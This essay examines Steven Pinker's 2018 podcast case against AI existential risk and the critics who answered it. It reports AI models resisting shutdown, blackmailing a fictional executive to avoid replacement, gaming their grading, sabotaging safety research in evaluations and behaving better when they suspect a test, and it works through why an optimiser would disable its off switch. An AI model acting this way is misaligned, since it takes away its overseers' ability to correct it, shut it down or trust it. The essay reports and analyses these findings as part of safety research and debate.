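# Steven Pinker's case against AI existential risk on the Lex Fridman Podcast

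## What Pinker said, and the dispute it was part of

Steven Pinker is a cognitive scientist and professor of psychology at Harvard University, known to general readers for books on language, the mind and human progress. In October 2018 Pinker appeared on a podcast hosted by Lex Fridman, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who worked on self-driving cars, and argued that the fear of AI destroying humanity rests on muddled thinking. Researchers use the term "existential risk" for a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Pinker said that people had described two kinds of existential threat from AI and that both were "incoherent".

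The conversation was the third episode of what is now the Lex Fridman Podcast, which began as the Artificial Intelligence Podcast, alongside an MIT course on artificial general intelligence. The publisher's feed dates the episode, *Steven Pinker*, to 17 October 2018 and gives its length as 38 minutes. Some accounts put it in 2019, perhaps because Fridman's page for the episode shows no date, but the conversation fits 2018. Fridman said that a quarrel from February 2018 had happened "in February", without giving a year, and he called *Enlightenment Now*, which came out early in 2018, Pinker's latest book. The transcript on the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's website is machine-made and contains errors, such as "fume" for "foom" (slang for a sudden jump in AI ability), so its wording may differ from the audio in places.

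Fridman opened with the meaning of life, and the two then compared biological and artificial neural networks. Pinker said that nothing in principle stops a silicon machine from doing what a human brain does. He doubted that anyone would bother to copy the brain in full, much as people still build with wood rather than synthesise a perfect substitute. His case against AI risk, which came next, therefore does not assume that machines can never match people.

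### The quarrel with Musk

The discussion of risk began with Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, who had often warned about AI. In February 2018, on *Wired*'s podcast *Geek's Guide to the Galaxy*, Pinker compared such warnings to the dire predictions about Y2K, the date bug that people expected to crash computers in 2000. He said that if Musk were serious about the threat, he would stop building self-driving cars. Schilling (2018), in *Elon Musk Fires Back at Harvard Psychologist Steven Pinker*, also reported a charge that Musk was hypocritical to warn about AI while being its "most energetic purveyor".

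Musk replied on Twitter on 27 February that Pinker did not understand the difference between narrow AI, such as the software in a car, and general AI, which has a million times more computing power and "an open-ended utility function". He added that if even Pinker missed this, humanity was "in deep trouble". Narrow AI does one defined job; Schilling's examples include the software that sets off an airbag or switches off a dryer when the clothes are dry. General AI would handle the whole range of tasks that people can do. A utility function is the measure that a system is meant to maximise, and Musk seems to have meant that a general system would have no fixed task to limit what it does.

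Morris took Musk's side in the *Fortune* article *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat* (2018). Morris pointed out that engineers design a Tesla not to run people over, which has little bearing on what a machine with something like a mind might one day decide to do. This is a fair objection to the quip about cars, but Pinker also had an answer that did not depend on cars. He gave it that April in *Steven Pinker* (Quillette, 2018), an email interview in which the online magazine's editors asked him about Musk's distinction. He replied that general AI did not exist and was "probably an incoherent concept", because intelligence makes sense only relative to particular goals and the knowledge needed to reach them. He added that, in any case, his argument extended to more powerful systems.

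In October Fridman read out both men's remarks and asked what Pinker had meant. Pinker joked about Musk's "intemperate" tweets, then moved on to the two existential threats and did not explain the line about cars. When Fridman came back to Musk a few minutes later, Pinker said that the distinction between special-purpose and general AI was not relevant, since engineers design every system to balance several goals at once. Musk's diagnosis was therefore mistaken, at least by then, because Pinker knew the distinction and denied that it mattered. Musk had asserted in a tweet that general AI is different, without saying why the difference should be dangerous. Others have made that argument, and Pinker's case has to be judged against theirs.

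### The case in outline

Pinker described two threats on air. The first was takeover, the idea that a machine smarter than humans will subjugate us as we subjugated other animals. He replied that this confuses intelligence with a will to power, which humans got from natural selection and a machine would have only if somebody built it in. The second was collateral damage, in which a machine pursues a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips or curing cancer, so single-mindedly that it kills everyone along the way. Pinker called this self-defeating because it requires designers and a machine that are brilliant and idiotic at the same time. Both answers rely on his trust in engineering practice. In his view, engineers do not put an untested system in charge of a power plant, and he saw no sign that they were about to start.

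Pinker also objected to the priority given to AI risk. He told Fridman that pandemics, cyberattacks, nuclear war and climate change are threats enough, that people have a limited "worry budget", and that too much dread may convince them that nothing can be done. He had never seen a scenario of AI catastrophe plausible enough to deserve large amounts of brainpower.

Fridman did not push back much. He called Pinker's view "refreshingly rational", and said that as someone who built these cars he found it "a little bit offensive" to hear that engineers would be clueless about safety. He did bring up the author Sam Harris, who holds that AI will obviously become an existential risk eventually and that people should worry now because nobody knows when. Pinker asked what exactly the fear was. Fridman suggested the paperclips, Pinker called them "totally fanciful", and the conversation moved on.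 Later Fridman asked for coaching on how to talk about AI to the podcast host Joe Rogan, who was worried about it, and Pinker recommended the relevant sections of *Enlightenment Now*. Six episodes later, Fridman interviewed Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Russell made the opposing case.

### The vocabulary of the dispute

Existential catastrophes include human extinction, for example by an asteroid, and other permanent harms of similar severity. A war that killed millions would not count if civilisation recovered. Grace and colleagues, who surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in 2024, asked about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and over half of the researchers gave AI at least a 10% chance of causing such an outcome. The blogger Scott Alexander, who later became Pinker's chief opponent,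 cites the survey in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) to show that the worry is common outside the AI companies.

The dispute is usually about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A system that outdid the best scientists, generals and salespeople at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can only play chess.

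Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Russell explained the difficulty to Fridman with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. The gods granted his wish, and he starved because his food and drink turned to gold too. In Russell's telling, the gods play the part of the machine. They carry out the wish as stated, and the fault lies in the wish. The paperclip maximiser is a modern version of the story, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything, including people, into paperclips. The goal is deliberately trivial, to show that a machine can do terrible harm without a wicked purpose.

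Arguments for taking AI risk seriously rest mainly on two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. For example, a programmer could set a superb chess engine to lose as quickly as possible, and it would use the same skill to lose. Pinker accepts something close to this. In a 2020 conversation with Russell, he said that what you want and how to get it are "two logically independent questions".

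The other claim, instrumental convergence, holds that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. A system that designs drugs and one that trades shares would both do better with more computers, and neither could finish its job if somebody turned it off. Russell told Fridman that, for such reasons, a machine sure of its objective might gather resources and defend itself against interference even without a lust for power built into it.

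Reward hacking is a more everyday problem. It happens when a system scores well on the measure used in training or testing without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Russell's example was social media software that is scored on how often users click. The company hopes the software will learn to show people what they like, but it can also raise its score by nudging users towards extreme tastes, which make their clicks easier to predict.

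Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build better AI, which then does the same, so that progress may accelerate. For example, an AI that found a better training method could help produce a more capable successor, which might find a better method still. On the podcast, Pinker called the idea that this could lead to a sudden jump "fanciful" and said that the techniques behind the recent progress, which needed huge numbers of examples, were not the kind that would produce one.

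### The same case, from 2015 to 2026

Pinker had been making this case for years before he met Fridman. In 2015 the website Edge asked scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. Pinker (2015) replied with a short essay, *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, that already contains the argument about power and the trust in engineers' safeguards. *Enlightenment Now*, his long defence of reason, science and progress, appeared early in 2018. The *Wired* podcast, the April interview and the Fridman episode followed later that year.

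On 15 June 2020, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, released a much longer exchange between Pinker and an expert opponent, Russell, on its AI Alignment Podcast. Lucas Perry hosted the episode, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). About forty minutes of it were about whether superintelligent AI threatens humanity, which is longer than the entire Fridman episode.

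In 2022 Pinker debated the nature of intelligence with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson on Aaronson's blog. The blog post *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) records a second round that July. Alexander and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus joined in. Pinker restated his view in March 2023, in a passage that the blog Marginal Revolution reprinted as *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023).

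Most recently, Pinker has exchanged open letters with Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*. Alexander co-wrote "AI 2027", an April 2025 forecast that includes an ending in which a superintelligent AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons in 2030. According to Pinker, Alexander has put the chance that AI will extinguish humanity at between one in five and one in three.

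Some of Pinker's posts on social media set off the exchange. On 20 September 2026 Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and offered to debate him "anywhere, anytime". Pinker (2026) declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, published in *Quillette*. He wrote that formal debates with an audience vote are a "spectator sport" and reward clever put-downs over accuracy. He apologised for any unintended offence, denied ever attacking Alexander by name, and stood by his description of most doom scenarios as preposterous, beginning with the paperclip maximiser. He also set out his arguments and invited a reply.

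Alexander (2026) replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He agreed that live debates are a bad way to find the truth, but said his aim had instead been to confront Pinker on stage about his public writing on AI, which he thought dishonourable. He then went through four of Pinker's arguments. Pinker (2026) answered on 23 November with a long essay in *Quillette*, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. The exchange is especially useful for judging what Pinker told Fridman, because in it he defends the same position against a persistent critic after eight more years of AI progress.

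Hardly anyone has replied to the episode itself, and most critics address these arguments as Pinker made them elsewhere. Musk and Morris responded to the *Wired* podcast. Phil Torres, a scholar of existential risk, criticized *Enlightenment Now* at length in *A Detailed Critique of One Section* and again in a later essay. The blog post *Steven Pinker misleads systematically about existential risk* (2019) recommended that essay three months after the episode. Russell discussed Pinker's arguments in an interview with Michael Shermer of Skeptic magazine. Commenters on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, discussed Pinker's debate with Aaronson in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*.

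This mostly does little harm, because the core of the case barely changed between the Edge essay and the podcast, and an objection to one usually applies to the other. But the wording did change. One Forum commenter objected to Pinker's talk of an "alpha-male lust for domination", a phrase that does not appear in the conversation with Fridman. There, Pinker said more mildly that intelligence and the drive to dominate come bundled together in humans, "particularly in men".

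## Does intelligence bring a desire for power?

Pinker's reply to the takeover scenario, that it confuses intelligence with a will to power, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans seek dominance because natural selection, a competitive process, gave them the urge.
2. The ability to solve problems is separate from the goals it serves.
3. An AI system gets its goals from the people who design it.
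4. So an AI system will not seek dominance unless somebody builds it to.

In the Fridman episode, Pinker said that a machine's goals "will be whatever we set its goals as". He made the argument at greater length in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay on the mathematician Norbert Wiener's warnings about technology, where he wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something".

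Critics often quote a sharper version of the podcast's "particularly in men" remark. In his 2015 Edge answer, partly reprinted in Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), Pinker wrote that AI dystopias "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Both versions are guesses about why people find the takeover story convincing. Neither gives a separate reason to think the story is false, so his case against it depends on his premises.

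The evolutionary premise is fairly well supported. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, defended it in their 2019 *Scientific American* article *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They wrote that intelligence doesn't create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Orangutans and elephants are among the most intelligent animals, yet orangutans live largely alone and female Asian elephants cooperate in groups without a clear hierarchy. In both species it is the males that fight over mates, and Zador and LeCun concluded that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

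These animals are good evidence that intelligence does not produce ambition by itself, but weaker evidence about a machine that learns from people. A language model starts by learning to predict a lot of human writing, much of which is about people scheming for position. Habits that evolution gave to primates could therefore reach a machine through text.

### Where Pinker and his critics agree

The claim that ability and goals are separate is close to the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in the 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*. Pinker draws on David Hume for this claim. In the 2021 New York Times interview *Steven Pinker Thinks Your Sense of Imminent Doom Is Wrong*, he cited Hume for the view that our ultimate values are neither rational nor irrational, since no argument can prove that a person should prefer health to sickness.

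People who worry about AI also accept that intelligence is separate from goals. Their argument depends on it, because a superintelligence would be safe if great intelligence brought good values with it. Pinker uses this separation to argue that a brilliant machine need not be a tyrant, which is compatible with Bostrom's conclusion from the same premise that it need not be kind.

The disagreement is about Pinker's conclusion and depends on what "seek" means. A person can seek money because they love it or because they want to buy a house. Pinker's premises make it unlikely that a machine would want power for its own sake, but they do not rule out that it would pursue power as a means to another goal.

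### Power as a means

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He claimed that a robot whose only goal is to play good chess would resist being turned off and try to acquire more resources. Bostrom generalised the point as instrumental convergence, and his list of useful means also includes keeping one's present goals and becoming more capable. Despite the idea's importance in the debate, only 21% of AI experts are familiar with it, according to the research summary *Instrumental Convergence*.

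Omohundro described these drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". Both sides accept that a designer could, in principle, build a machine that does not behave this way. They disagree about how hard that is and what happens by default.

A system can have an incentive to resist being switched off even without a desire for power or a fear of death, and a designer has to counteract that incentive. Suppose a system's only goal is to finish one task. It succeeds 90% of the time if it keeps running, but there is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off first, in which case it fails. If it leaves the switch working, its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. If it disables the switch, the chance is 0.90, so a system that simply picks the option with the better chance will disable it.

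Suppose a finished task is worth 1 point and the designer subtracts a penalty whenever the system disables the switch. Disabling scores 0.90 minus the penalty and accepting still scores 0.72, so any penalty above 0.18 removes the incentive. That threshold is the value of the task times the chance of success times the chance of interruption (1 × 0.9 × 0.2). It rises with the task's value, so if the same task is worth 100 points, the penalty must exceed 18. If the system expects the penalty only when somebody notices, and puts the chance of that at one in ten, the penalty for the 1-point task must exceed 1.8.

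Pinker's conclusion depends on designers including this penalty and making it large enough for every task the system may take on. The penalty must also cover every route to the same result, since talking operators out of using the switch benefits the system as much as disabling it. And the training must work, so that the finished system treats interference as something to avoid. The critics also have to assume that the penalty will be missing, too small or badly learned in at least one powerful system, and that such a system will weigh its options roughly as the example describes.

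On the podcast, Pinker briefly addressed a related worry, that we might give a machine the goal of maximising its own power source, and called that goal "self evidently idiotic". It would be idiotic, but Omohundro's chess robot doesn't have that goal. Pinker came closer to the point when he told Fridman that a truly intelligent system takes several constraints into account "by definition". In the robot's case, he seems to think that intelligence supplies the penalty. That is hard to reconcile with his own premise that goals are separate from intelligence. An intelligent system can be very good at balancing its goals, but if leaving the off switch alone isn't one of them, the system won't weigh it against the others.

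*Tech Prophecy* also gives a reply that does not depend on what the machine wants. Even a system with a will to power would remain "an impotent brain in a vat", Pinker wrote, because it would need people to build its processors, supply its electricity and connect it to the world. He was still using this argument in 2026. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satirical verdict on the open letters, summarises Pinker's view as treating the machine's reliance on human-made chips and power as insurance against apocalypse, and Alexander's as expecting people to hand over the power themselves. Machines do rely on people in this way for now, but how long that lasts depends on what people choose to connect.

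### LeCun, Zador and Russell

The most direct argument about the off switch took place in 2019, in the comments under LeCun's post announcing the *Scientific American* article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a toy problem in which an agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. There is some probability, however small, that a human will switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The best policy for getting the coffee includes pressing the button. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation" and said it involved no hatred or built-in survival instinct.

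LeCun replied that he understood the argument but thought it relevant only in a fantasy world where people are smart enough to build superintelligent machines and "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them moronic objectives with no safeguards. He argued that a robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee, so its owner can turn it off then. Designers would include safety terms in the objective from the start and would keep a way to add more if something unforeseen went wrong. People could also physically attack a rogue machine. If all else failed, he thought a second machine built only to stop the first would win, given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

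The point about the delivered coffee holds for errands, but many useful jobs, such as running a power grid, have no end. The safety terms work like the penalty in the example, so they raise the same questions about how large they should be and what they should cover. Adding terms later is how people normally fix software, but a system that scores its options by its present objective has a reason to resist changes to that objective, just as it does to resist the switch. This is why Bostrom's list includes keeping one's goals.

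Zador instead questioned whether attacking the human is the best solution. People retaliate, and they might build armed "protector robots", so an attack could keep the robot from fetching the coffee. In the example, if a failed attempt to disable the switch means the task fails, disabling is still the better choice as long as the chance of failure is below 20%, the chance that the operators would have switched the system off anyway. Zador is therefore right about weak machines, which would probably fail, but the risk of failure shrinks as machines become more capable, so his argument is weaker in the cases that worry people most. He added that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around the switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to prevent.

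Russell's best answer to LeCun drew on Facebook, LeCun's own employer. LeCun had said that objectives can change quickly when problems surface, and gave the example that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell replied that the example supported his own argument. LeCun thought people would have to be extremely stupid to give a very powerful machine a bad objective, yet Facebook had given one to a platform that reaches billions of people for hours every day. Russell has the better argument on whether competent people choose bad objectives. LeCun can still say that Facebook noticed and changed course, but its software had no means of resisting the change, and the off-switch problem concerns systems that do.

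Russell's own remedy is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. If a machine is uncertain what people want, the off switch becomes useful to it. Russell worked this out with Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Suppose a machine assigns an action a 60% chance of gaining its user 10 points and a 40% chance of losing the user 10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 points on average. If the machine waits, and the user allows the action when it is good and switches the machine off when it is bad, the average is 6 points, so the machine does better by leaving the switch alone. This advantage shrinks if its model predicts that the user will make mistakes, and disappears once the machine is certain of its objective. *Instrumental Convergence* describes this kind of safeguard as fragile when the machine's model of people is wrong.

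Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who moderated the 2019 argument, suspected that much of it came down to tolerance for risk. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing misaligned values, while Russell was not, given what was at stake. Bengio also worried that nobody can rule out a single person releasing a dangerous system through stupidity or greed for power, which bears directly on Pinker's caveat "unless somebody builds it to". Pinker's advice about a malevolent, tamperproof computer in *Tech Prophecy* is "Don't build one", which is sound but only protects people if everyone follows it.

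The researcher Alex Turner later complained, in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, that everyone involved had missed the real question. He thought they should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is the best policy in the real world, or how likely a system is to learn to seek power. These probabilities can differ, because training may produce a system that never finds the best policy or never looks for it.

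The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow found mixed evidence on the first probability in *Instrumental Divergence*. He considered imaginary agents with randomly chosen desires and found that they would tend to keep their desires and to make choices that leave more options open later. He did not find a general tendency to gather resources or preserve themselves, and he concluded that his results give Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weak support. Arepo (2026) goes further in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, arguing that the concept is too unclear to have produced real predictions and that, on its best reading, it is a poor model of how AI behaves. The off-switch example avoids this criticism because its assumptions are explicit, though experiments are needed to determine whether actual systems meet them.

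### What the tests found

In *Tech Prophecy*, Pinker said that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". At the time, researchers had little reason to check. By 2025 they had models that could use a computer on their own, and they began testing whether these models would let people turn them off.

The best-known experiments are from Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave models simple maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the models saw a notice that the machine would shut down before they finished. Several leading models sometimes interfered with the shutdown mechanism even when explicitly told not to, and the rate reached 97% in some versions of the experiment. *Instrumental Convergence* gives a rate above 90% for Grok 4, a model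 from Elon Musk's company xAI.

Researchers disagree about what this means. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an early version of the experiment. They argued that the models were confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When the researchers made it clear that the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Palisade also found that wording had a large effect, but in its experiments clearer instructions did not always stop the resistance. Oddly, models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing rules.

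Confusion over instructions is a much less alarming explanation than a will to survive. It fits LeCun's position, since a clear safety term seems to have fixed at least one version of the problem. It fits Pinker's less well, because instrumental convergence predicts that a system will put finishing its task ahead of letting itself be shut down, even without a will to survive.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested a more dramatic conflict in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Its researchers had 16 models from several developers handle email at fictional companies, and gave each model information that it was about to be replaced or that the company's plans conflicted with its assigned goal. In one scenario they also included compromising information about the executive responsible, and Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models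 few other options, and said they knew of no such behaviour in real use. A sceptic can fairly suspect that the models were completing a familiar kind of story, but a model with real access to email can do harm even if it is only acting out a story.

Neither experiment found a machine that craves power, so the results do not undermine Pinker's first two premises. They do count against his premise that AI gets its goals from its designers, since no developer set out to build a model that interferes with its own shutdown. Developers reward some outputs, discourage others, and then test the result, rather than writing goals into a modern model line by line. The commentator thezvi wrote of the Claude 4 tests in *Claude 4 You* that "we really don't know how to steer the details" of how these models behave. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence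 to cause human extinction, go much further in *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025). They hold that a superintelligent system is very likely to pursue the wrong goals. The experiments do not establish that, but they do show that "whatever we set its goals as" is too simple a description of how a model comes to behave as it does.

Other tests look for sabotage, because a system that wanted to keep its goals or avoid correction might start by undermining the people and tools that monitor it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulates models at work inside an AI company and checks whether they sabotage the safety research they are supposed to help with. It has tested early versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 this way. In 2025 Anthropic published an assessment of the sabotage risk from its own models, which it judged very low but not negligible.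 METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, agreed about the level of risk but questioned some of Anthropic's reasoning and evidence.

Pinker's side can point to a more recent result. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) reported in October that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Dragan also worked with Russell on the off-switch game. If instrumental convergence meant that every capable system must act against its overseers whenever it can, Argon would be a counterexample. On Omohundro's more careful version, Argon's developers may have counteracted the tendency, at least in the situations they thought to test.

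Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of alignment when the developer used the same test to guide training, because the released model is then almost bound to pass. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist discusses such a case in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, in which a developer ran the same evaluations on many snapshots of a model during training and used the results to guide the process. Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in under 7% of those in which it said it was being tested.

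## Would a capable system misread its goal?

The second threat that Pinker described in the Fridman episode involves no wish for power. It comes from a harmless goal that a machine pursues too literally. Besides the paperclip machine, Pinker imagined one that tries to cure cancer by using people as guinea pigs in lethal experiments, and one that brings about world peace by killing everyone, since without people there is no fighting. He called these stories "self defeating", because anyone who believes them has to accept two odd combinations:

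1. The designers are brilliant enough to build a system that can cure cancer, but too stupid to say what they mean by curing it.
2. The system is clever enough to cure cancer, but too stupid to work out that its designers did not mean killing everyone.

Pinker had already made the argument in *Enlightenment Now*, in a passage that appeared in *Popular Science* as *We're told to fear robots* (2018). His examples include a machine that floods a town to keep the water behind a dam at the right level. In the book, he presents the designers as stupid because they hand over control without testing the system, whereas with Fridman he stressed their failure to say what they meant.

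This kind of disaster happens only if the designers state the goal badly and the machine follows their wording instead of what they meant. Pinker therefore has to be right about only one of these failures, while his critics have to show that both can happen in the same system.

### Clever designers and bad goals

Pinker assumes that people who can build a cancer-curing machine can also specify what curing cancer means. That would be reasonable if building the machine were the harder task, but Russell thinks that stating what people want may be impossible. In the 2020 Future of Life Institute conversation, he compared the problem to one in moral philosophy, where G. E. Moore objected to defining a good decision as one that maximises pleasure. Nobody calls Moore naive for pointing out that definition's flaws. Russell said that if Pinker thought the right goal was easy to specify, he should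 write it out in his next paper, and other people would look for ways it could fail.

Some of Pinker's earlier remarks support Russell. He told Fridman that curing cancer is "probably an incoherent goal" because there are so many kinds of cancer, and he asked how anyone would specify world peace. He meant this to show that the scenarios are unrealistic. But if these goals are so hard to specify, a designer who specifies one badly need not be an idiot. Pinker can still argue that sensible people would never give a powerful machine such a goal, but that is a prediction about how people will behave, and a scenario in which they behave otherwise is not self-contradictory.

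Pinker made this prediction to Russell directly, saying that money was pouring into AI but not into "super-optimizers tasked with curing cancer and with the power to kidnap people". Russell had just accused him of attacking straw men. Russell said the paperclip story was a thought experiment meant to show how badly people judge the consequences of innocent-sounding goals, and that Bostrom did not consider it one of the likelier ways for humanity to end. Pinker replied that he had taken the cancer example from Russell's own book. He agreed that a super-optimiser with a single goal would be a menace, and later conceded that he had perhaps overestimated the common sense of AI researchers.

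Russell also used an example he credited to the inventor Danny Hillis, which treats the fossil fuel industry as an algorithm that maximises something like quarterly profits. The industry employs many intelligent people, yet it has kept pursuing profit at the expense of the climate long after others warned about the damage. Pinker preferred a simpler explanation, that people like energy, fossil fuels are the most convenient source, and nobody has had to pay for the harm they do. A harm that nobody pays for is exactly what Russell means by a concern missing from the objective, so Pinker's explanation hardly rebuts him. It does show that the problem is old and that societies have survived it so far.

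### Artificial stupidity

Pinker supports his case with an argument about what intelligence is. He told Fridman that engineers who want a fast car still install brakes, and that any well-designed system trades off several goals. He called a system that pursued one goal and ignored every side effect "artificial stupidity" rather than artificial intelligence.

Pinker gave the same answer to Musk's complaint that he had confused narrow AI with general AI. He said his point about balancing several goals is "even more true" of general intelligence, because a system that deserves to be called generally intelligent would notice more of what matters. He had made the same argument in the April 2018 *Quillette* interview, where he added that no technologically sophisticated society would invent a single-minded paperclip maker and then give it power.

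Pinker illustrated the point with a self-driving car. If a passenger asks for the shortest route to the airport, the car will not drive in a straight line through people, trees and fences, because that is not what anyone means by the shortest route. To test this argument with invented numbers, suppose the car has three options: a straight line that takes 10 minutes and hits one person, a quiet street past a school that takes 22 minutes, and the main road, which takes 25. The car gives each route a score and picks the lowest.

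| Route | Minutes only | With a cost for hitting people | With the school counted too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 10 | 1,010 | 1,010 |
| Street past the school | 22 | 22 | 32 |
| Main road | 25 | 25 | 25 |

A car designed only to minimize travel time would drive through the crowd, and Pinker is right that nobody would build it. If the designers add a penalty of 1,000 minutes for hitting a person, the car takes the street past the school instead. Traffic there disturbs lessons, which the town would consider as bad as a 10-minute delay, but the designers didn't think of that. A car that also accounted for the disturbance would take the main road. Because the main road is three minutes slower, the omission changes the car's route whenever the disturbance is considered worse than a three-minute delay.

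The car in the middle column already balances two goals. Russell told the Future of Life Institute podcast that whether a system has one goal or many is a "red herring", and pointed out that the software Uber uses to get people to the airport also takes several goals into account. However many goals a system has, together they produce a single ranking of possible futures, and that ranking will be wrong wherever something important is missing. A designer could list a thousand concerns and still leave out a million. Russell said that no list of human values mentions the colour of the sky, yet many people would be upset if a machine turned it orange with pink stripes.

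He also claimed that a powerful optimiser will tend to push whatever is missing from its list to an extreme, because doing so helps with the things on the list. If the software directs 500 cars a morning and each saves three minutes by passing the school, it will send all 500 that way to save 1,500 minutes. The noise is then far worse than any one driver would have caused, but the software doesn't factor it in.

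Pinker answered that the frightening stories still involve systems with one goal, and that no system can eliminate the risk of every possible failure. He has a point about scale, because a noisy street is far less serious than extinction. In an ordinary town, the school would complain and the company would change the software. Russell's argument shows why a designer should expect omissions, but not that one of them will be fatal. For that to happen, the system would have to act on a very large scale, and people would have to notice too late or be unable to correct it.

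Pinker also argued that the worry contradicts itself, because if the world is too complicated for engineers to foresee every failure, it is also too complicated for a machine to control the way it does in the stories. This is a good argument against a machine that never makes mistakes, but it is less reassuring about a powerful machine that does. Pinker himself said that a system aspiring to superintelligence would probably "display various forms of error and stupidity".

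Russell's remedy, a machine that is uncertain about what people want, would suit the airport car, which could ask before using an unfamiliar street. But Russell admitted that his approach can also fail, because human preferences can change and a machine might change them. For example, the car could persuade the school that noise is good for concentration, and then drive past without being penalized.

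### Understanding and caring

Pinker's claim about the machine has held up better than his claim about its designers. In the Popular Science extract, he wrote that intelligence includes the ability to interpret a speaker's intentions in context. He joked that a robot told to "Kill the light" would shoot it only in a television comedy like *Get Smart*.

Actual machines used to be quite bad at this. In 2020 Pinker complained to Russell that people who asked for nearby fast food that was not McDonald's got a list of McDonald's restaurants. Today's language models handle such requests easily and usually grasp what a person means even when the wording is loose. Someone who asks one for a way to cure cancer can expect it to assume that the patients should live. As Pinker's account of intelligence would lead us to expect, systems became better at interpreting people as they became more capable,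 and the literal-minded genie became a poor model of advanced AI.

However, understanding what somebody wants is different from wanting it too. A con artist has to understand a victim's hopes very well to exploit them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses evolution to make the point. Natural selection shaped people to leave many surviving children, but most people who learn this carry on caring about other things, and many use contraception.

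The analogy is limited because evolution could not talk to early humans, inspect their brains or retrain them when they went wrong, whereas AI developers can do all of these things to some extent with their models. The example shows that a trained mind can understand the purpose of its training without sharing it, but it provides little evidence about how often that will happen.

Pinker also cannot easily reject the distinction, because he relies on it himself. In replying to the takeover scenario, he separates what a system wants from how well it reasons, and he told Russell that "the ability to reason doesn't by itself give you moral goals". On that view, a machine could work out exactly what its users meant and still not have the goal of doing it. Pinker did suggest one way that reasoning could lead to morality. An agent whose interests depend on how others treat it cannot expect to persuade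 them that only its own interests count, so it has a reason to adopt something like the Golden Rule. But this reason is strongest for an agent that needs other people's cooperation, and the scenarios concern machines that no longer need it.

Russell thought Pinker was using "intelligent" to mean something like "behaves as we would wish". Under that definition, he said, there is no problem, but nobody has explained how to build such a system. Pinker likes to quote Russell's remark that engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, because they just call it building bridges. Pinker takes this to mean that avoiding idiotic disasters is part of AI. But a badly built bridge can carry traffic for years before it falls, and a system Pinker would call stupid may be very good at chemistry or writing software.

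In 2023, the political writer Richard Hanania published an email exchange with Pinker prompted by Hanania's article on diminishing returns to intelligence. Pinker again asked why anyone would have an AI pursue a single goal monomaniacally. Some readers answered that he had misunderstood the fear, which was that developers might be unable to write a goal without loopholes, and might be unable to tell what goals a system had after they trained it.

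Another reader thought both sides were mistaken, because training an AI with a simple score does not make that score the AI's goal, just as people do not set out to maximise their evolutionary fitness. I find this the most useful reply because it counts against both the paperclip story, which assumes that a powerful AI will maximise something simple, and Pinker's assurance that a machine's goals are whatever we set.

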